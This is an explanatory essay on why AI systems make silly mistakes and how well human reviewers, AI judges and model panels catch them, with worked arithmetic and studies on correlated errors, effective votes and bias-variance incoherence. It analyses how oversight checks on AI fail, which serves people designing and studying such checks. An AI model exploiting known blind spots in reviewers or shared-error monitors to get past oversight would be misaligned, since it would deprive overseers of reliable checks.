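According to ConsumerAffairs' *AI isn't always as smart as we think it is*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted in 2022 that the discrepancy might diminish over time, but one of the study's authors said the results proved otherwise. Later evidence partly supports Sutskever. On the cleaned elementary tests, o1 made only 13 errors in 2,752 questions. Yet in July 2026, GPT-5.4 met an object-presence requirement in only 47% of runs, and the best model without tools solved about a tenth of the ActiveVision image questions. Models have become much more reliable on easy text questions, but users still can't assume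 that a task that is easy for a person is easy for a model.

Viral examples do exaggerate how often models fail, since people share the failures and not the thousands of ordinary answers. Developers also fix specific failures, as the later polls on the car wash question suggest. But to show that the underlying weakness is gone, a model has to succeed on new questions of the same type that the developer has never seen.

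### Whether machines err like people

Another reply is that people make silly mistakes too. Courts, hospitals and offices have designed their checks around human mistakes, so this reply is more reassuring if AI systems make similar ones.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares human and machine reasoning on ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. The human answers came from more than 1,700 people, and the machine answers came from two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, with the second run at three levels of reasoning effort.

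To explain a wrong answer, the researchers started from a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model proposed small edits to it, and the researchers kept an edited program only if it produced exactly that wrong answer. They found such a program for about half of the human mistakes they analysed and for 51% to 63% of the machine mistakes.

In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the odd shape red and the others blue. Many people instead coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Picking the wrong feature in this way was the most common type of explained mistake for both people and models. Both also tended to adopt rules simpler than the correct one.

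However, people and the models made mistakes on different puzzles. Puzzle difficulty for people and for a model had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 would mean that the order of difficulty was the same. Between the model configurations, the correlation was 0.49 to 0.82. Some of that agreement is unsurprising because three of the four configurations are the same model at different settings, but even the lowest correlation between configurations is higher than any between people and a model.

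A human reviewer who finds different cases hard than a model does can catch mistakes that a second model would repeat, but will be unreliable at judging which answers need checking. The evidence gives only a rough idea of how human and model mistakes compare in medicine or law, because it comes from one kind of puzzle and two open models, and about half of the mistakes on each side remain unexplained.

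### Reviewing decisions that are nearly always right

Many organisations plan to catch AI mistakes by having a person approve each decision. Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and 0.5% are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes, the arithmetic is:

1,000,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.8) = 1,000 mistakes that get through

An 80% catch rate would be hard to sustain, because a reviewer who spends one minute on each decision sees a mistake only about once every three hours and 20 minutes. Every approval in between turns out to be right. Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If they do this to 0.1% of the 995,000 correct ones, they add 995 new mistakes, nearly doubling the number they failed to catch.

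Some mistakes are also much easier to catch than others. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 are obvious and reviewers catch them all, while the other 2,000 are plausible and reviewers catch half. The overall catch rate is still 80%. If the developer then eliminates the obvious mistakes, the system's error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.2%, but 1,000 mistakes still get through, because reviewers were already catching all the ones that were eliminated.

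Zhou and colleagues asked participants to mark the models' answers as correct, incorrect or evasive, or to say that they were unsure. Participants accepted wrong answers too often for safe use in most combinations of task and difficulty. The exceptions were easy additions and many of the anagrams, where answers are simple to check. Participants could recognise hard questions but still often accepted wrong answers to them.

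This is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. But the participants were mostly not experts, and they judged models from 2023 or earlier. They may also have missed some errors because they didn't know the right answers. The study can't be used to estimate how often, say, a pharmacist checking prescriptions in 2026 would catch an error.

People can also trust a machine too little. In the study of American physicians that tested GPT-5.4, doctors left many of the model's good recommendations out of their plans. Other checks fail for reasons unrelated to trust. In the Waymo case, the software stopped the car and sent a query to a remote assistant, who wrongly replied that no school bus was signalling. The assistant made that mistake without deferring to the software.

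An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes, which supports the reply that checks can be engineered. It can plant known mistakes among the decisions and count how many the reviewers find. If reviewers catch 400 of 500 planted mistakes, the catch rate is 80%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. The planted mistakes need to be as plausible as the real ones, or the measured rate will be too high.

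Reviewers can also concentrate on the decisions where the system is least confident. Suppose the least confident 10% of decisions contain 3,000 of the 5,000 mistakes. Reviewers who check only those decisions find a mistake in about one of every 33, instead of one in 200, if they catch them all. If they still catch only 80%, they miss 600 mistakes, and the 2,000 in the unreviewed decisions also get through. That leaves 2,600 mistakes, compared with 1,000 when every decision is reviewed, but reviewers do a tenth of the work. The method works only if the system is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, which was barely true of some agents in the Princeton study.

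### When several systems make the same mistake

Suppose three AI reviewers are each wrong 5% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, and the second and third reviewers add nothing.

Real systems fall in between. In one simple model, all three reviewers share a single judgement in 40% of cases and judge independently in the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.4 between any two. The majority is then wrong 2.4% of the time. Unanimous agreement loses even more of its value, because all three reviewers are wrong together in about 2% of cases, compared with about 0.01% if they were independent.

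*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

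Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and architectures. An organisation that buys the two best models from different companies may therefore find that the second is a weaker check on the first than it expected.

These comparisons overstate the problem somewhat. People, like models, are drawn to tempting wrong options, so random choice is a weak baseline. Also, when the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error. This would raise the measured agreement most for the most accurate models.

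Later studies with newer models still found that panels helped little. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models, and those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged answers, and the best three-member jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither on two sets of sentence pairs, MNLI and SNLI, and picked the better of two answers on RewardBench.

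| Test | Models voting | Majority correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| SLMJury | 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |
| Kohli, MNLI sentence pairs | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, SNLI sentence pairs | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Shared errors are only part of the reason, since several weak models can outvote a strong one even if their errors are independent. The comparison also favours the single model, because identifying the best one requires a test with reliable answers.

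Kohli therefore estimated how many independent votes the nine models were worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the MNLI pairs, φ was 0.391, so nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. If the average correlation stayed the same, adding models could never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Having the models write out their reasoning first lowered the figure to 1.9.

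All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. This figure calls for caution because an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, who were themselves divided on many pairs. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only about 2.7 independent votes. The result was similar on RewardBench, at 2.0 votes, and its answer key does not depend on such a majority.

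Human judges did better on this measure, and ten of them were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. The comparison is rough because the judges' own majority set the answer key and Kohli estimated the figure by drawing labels at random from the pooled human answers. Still, it fits the finding that people and models struggle with different ARC puzzles.

Mixing different kinds of judge may reduce the overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies on RewardBench, about the same as between Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one was only 0.07. But a more independent judge can make the panel worse if it is often wrong, and the study found that more independent evidence did not always produce a more accurate majority.

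An alternative to counting votes is to examine the models' reasoning, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) does. This may recover some right answers that a vote discards. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but a person or program still has to identify which one. A database lookup or a software test can often do this better than another model, because it isn't prone to the same errors.

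Shared mistakes also affect people who apply to several organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that used language models to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%.

However, random ranking is not a fair ideal, because twenty employers with perfect judgement and the same vacancy would all interview the same quarter of applicants and reject the rest. The simulation shows that models agree, but not that the excluded applicants deserved interviews. Agreement harms applicants when the shared judgement is wrong, because they can't escape it by applying elsewhere. People who appeal a decision to an office that uses a similar model face the same problem.

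A single correction can fix a shared fault in every copy, as the Waymo update showed. This advantage is smaller when the copies belong to different companies, because each company has to find and fix the fault itself.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose one system makes 20,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and each costs £10 to put right. A second system makes 1,000 mistakes, but ten of them cost £1 million each and the rest cost £10 each.

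| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Minor mistakes | 20,000 | 990 |
| Severe mistakes | 0 | 10 |
| Total cost | £200,000 | about £10 million |

The second system makes a twentieth as many errors but costs 50 times as much. In a test of 1,000 decisions, the first system would probably make about 20 mistakes and the second just one minor mistake, so the second would look far better.

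Industries where failures kill people set separate limits for severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets this target by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of separate parts. Two components that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, provided the failures are independent. The evidence on correlated errors rules out that assumption when one language model checks another.

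An average can also hide variation between runs. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of models for medical assessment, ran 12 models three times each. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed to complete it in at least one run. Someone who tried such a model once might have ranked it among the best. Still, this kind of failure is less dangerous than a plausible mistake because it is easy to notice.

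### Erratic and systematic failures

An occasional failure and a consistent one need different remedies. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by splitting a model's error into bias and variance:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much individual runs differ from that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's incoherence. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p and failures count as 1, the formula becomes

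1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

An agent that succeeds on 80% of runs of every task has an error of 0.20, of which 0.04 is bias² and 0.16 is variance. Its incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is therefore 80%. An agent that always completes the same 80% of its tasks and always fails the rest has the same average error, but all of it is bias, so its incoherence is zero.

The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, ran most tasks at least 30 times per model. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Failures were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. The difficulty of those questions doesn't fully explain this, because longer runs of the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, with little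 difference in accuracy.

The effect of model size on coherence depended on how hard the questions were. In the Qwen3 family, larger models showed less bias and less variance. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy.

For silly errors, the result on easy questions matters more. If it holds for current models, their remaining mistakes on easy tasks will tend to recur, and asking the same model again will help less. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. Testers do at least have a good chance of finding a consistent mistake before release.

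Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to fail more like industrial accidents than like agents consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Their experiments can't support so broad a claim. The main tasks all had clear right answers and, in the researchers' view, suitable training goals. They say that badly specified goals could make bias dominate. The models they tested date from 2025, and they measure incoherence as a share of the error, so a model can become more incoherent while failing less often. Averaging repeated attempts is also impossible for many real actions, such as sending a payment.

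### When to use a system that makes silly mistakes

Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI systems should be more reliable the more autonomously they act. A programmer can reject an assistant's bad suggestion before it does damage, but an agent that issues refunds by itself has no such safeguard. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works on its own. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work, and investigate incidents the way airlines do.

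The weak point of this position is that it relies on human reviewers to catch the system's mistakes. If people approve almost everything a system recommends, it can have nearly the same effect as one that decides. Its autonomy in practice depends on how often reviewers catch its mistakes, which the organisation has to measure.

Zhou and colleagues are more sceptical and call reliance on human oversight a hazard where the truth is critical. They recommend that specialised models in medicine and similar fields learn to decline questions, or work with a second AI system that supervises them. Declining questions addresses the problem directly but leaves more work for people. An AI supervisor is less useful the more mistakes it shares with the model it supervises.

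A competing view is that society should use a system wherever it reduces the total number of errors, however absurd the remaining ones look. If a system prevents 100 ordinary mistakes and makes 10 silly ones, rejecting it results in 90 more mistakes. Two of the cases support this view. Kenyan clinicians made fewer errors with an AI check, and Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, despite passing stopped school buses.

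The view needs three qualifications:

- It should count harm, not errors, or the second system in the cost example would win.
- It needs a human baseline for the same work. Without one, as with gun detectors and most questions people ask chatbots, nobody can tell whether the total would fall.
- The people who benefit may not be the people who suffer. A lower total is little comfort to a patient whom the old system would have treated correctly, so organisations still need a way to appeal and to compensate those affected.

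With these qualifications, the two positions often lead to the same decision. A driverless car is highly autonomous, so Rabanser and colleagues' rule requires strong evidence, which crash data from millions of miles of driving can provide. The positions differ most when a system performs well on average but has had little testing for rare, severe failures. Someone who wants to minimise total harm might accept the uncertainty if the expected benefit is large, while someone who applies the aviation approach would wait. That delay would harm the people whom the system could have helped.

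Organisations can automate only the decisions that are easy to reverse and have people make the others. Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims, and its system would approve 70,000 and refuse 30,000, with 2% of each group wrong. The 1,400 mistaken approvals would cost money, some of which the office could recover, but the 600 mistaken refusals could leave people unable to pay their rent.

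Reviewing only the refusals would take 30% of the work of reviewing every decision. If staff caught 80% of the mistakes, the number of wrongly refused claimants would fall from 600 to 120. The task would still be monotonous, because only one in every 50 refusals would be a mistake. The office could plant known mistakes to check whether staff catch 80% of them. It could also let refused claimants appeal to someone who has not seen the system's answer.
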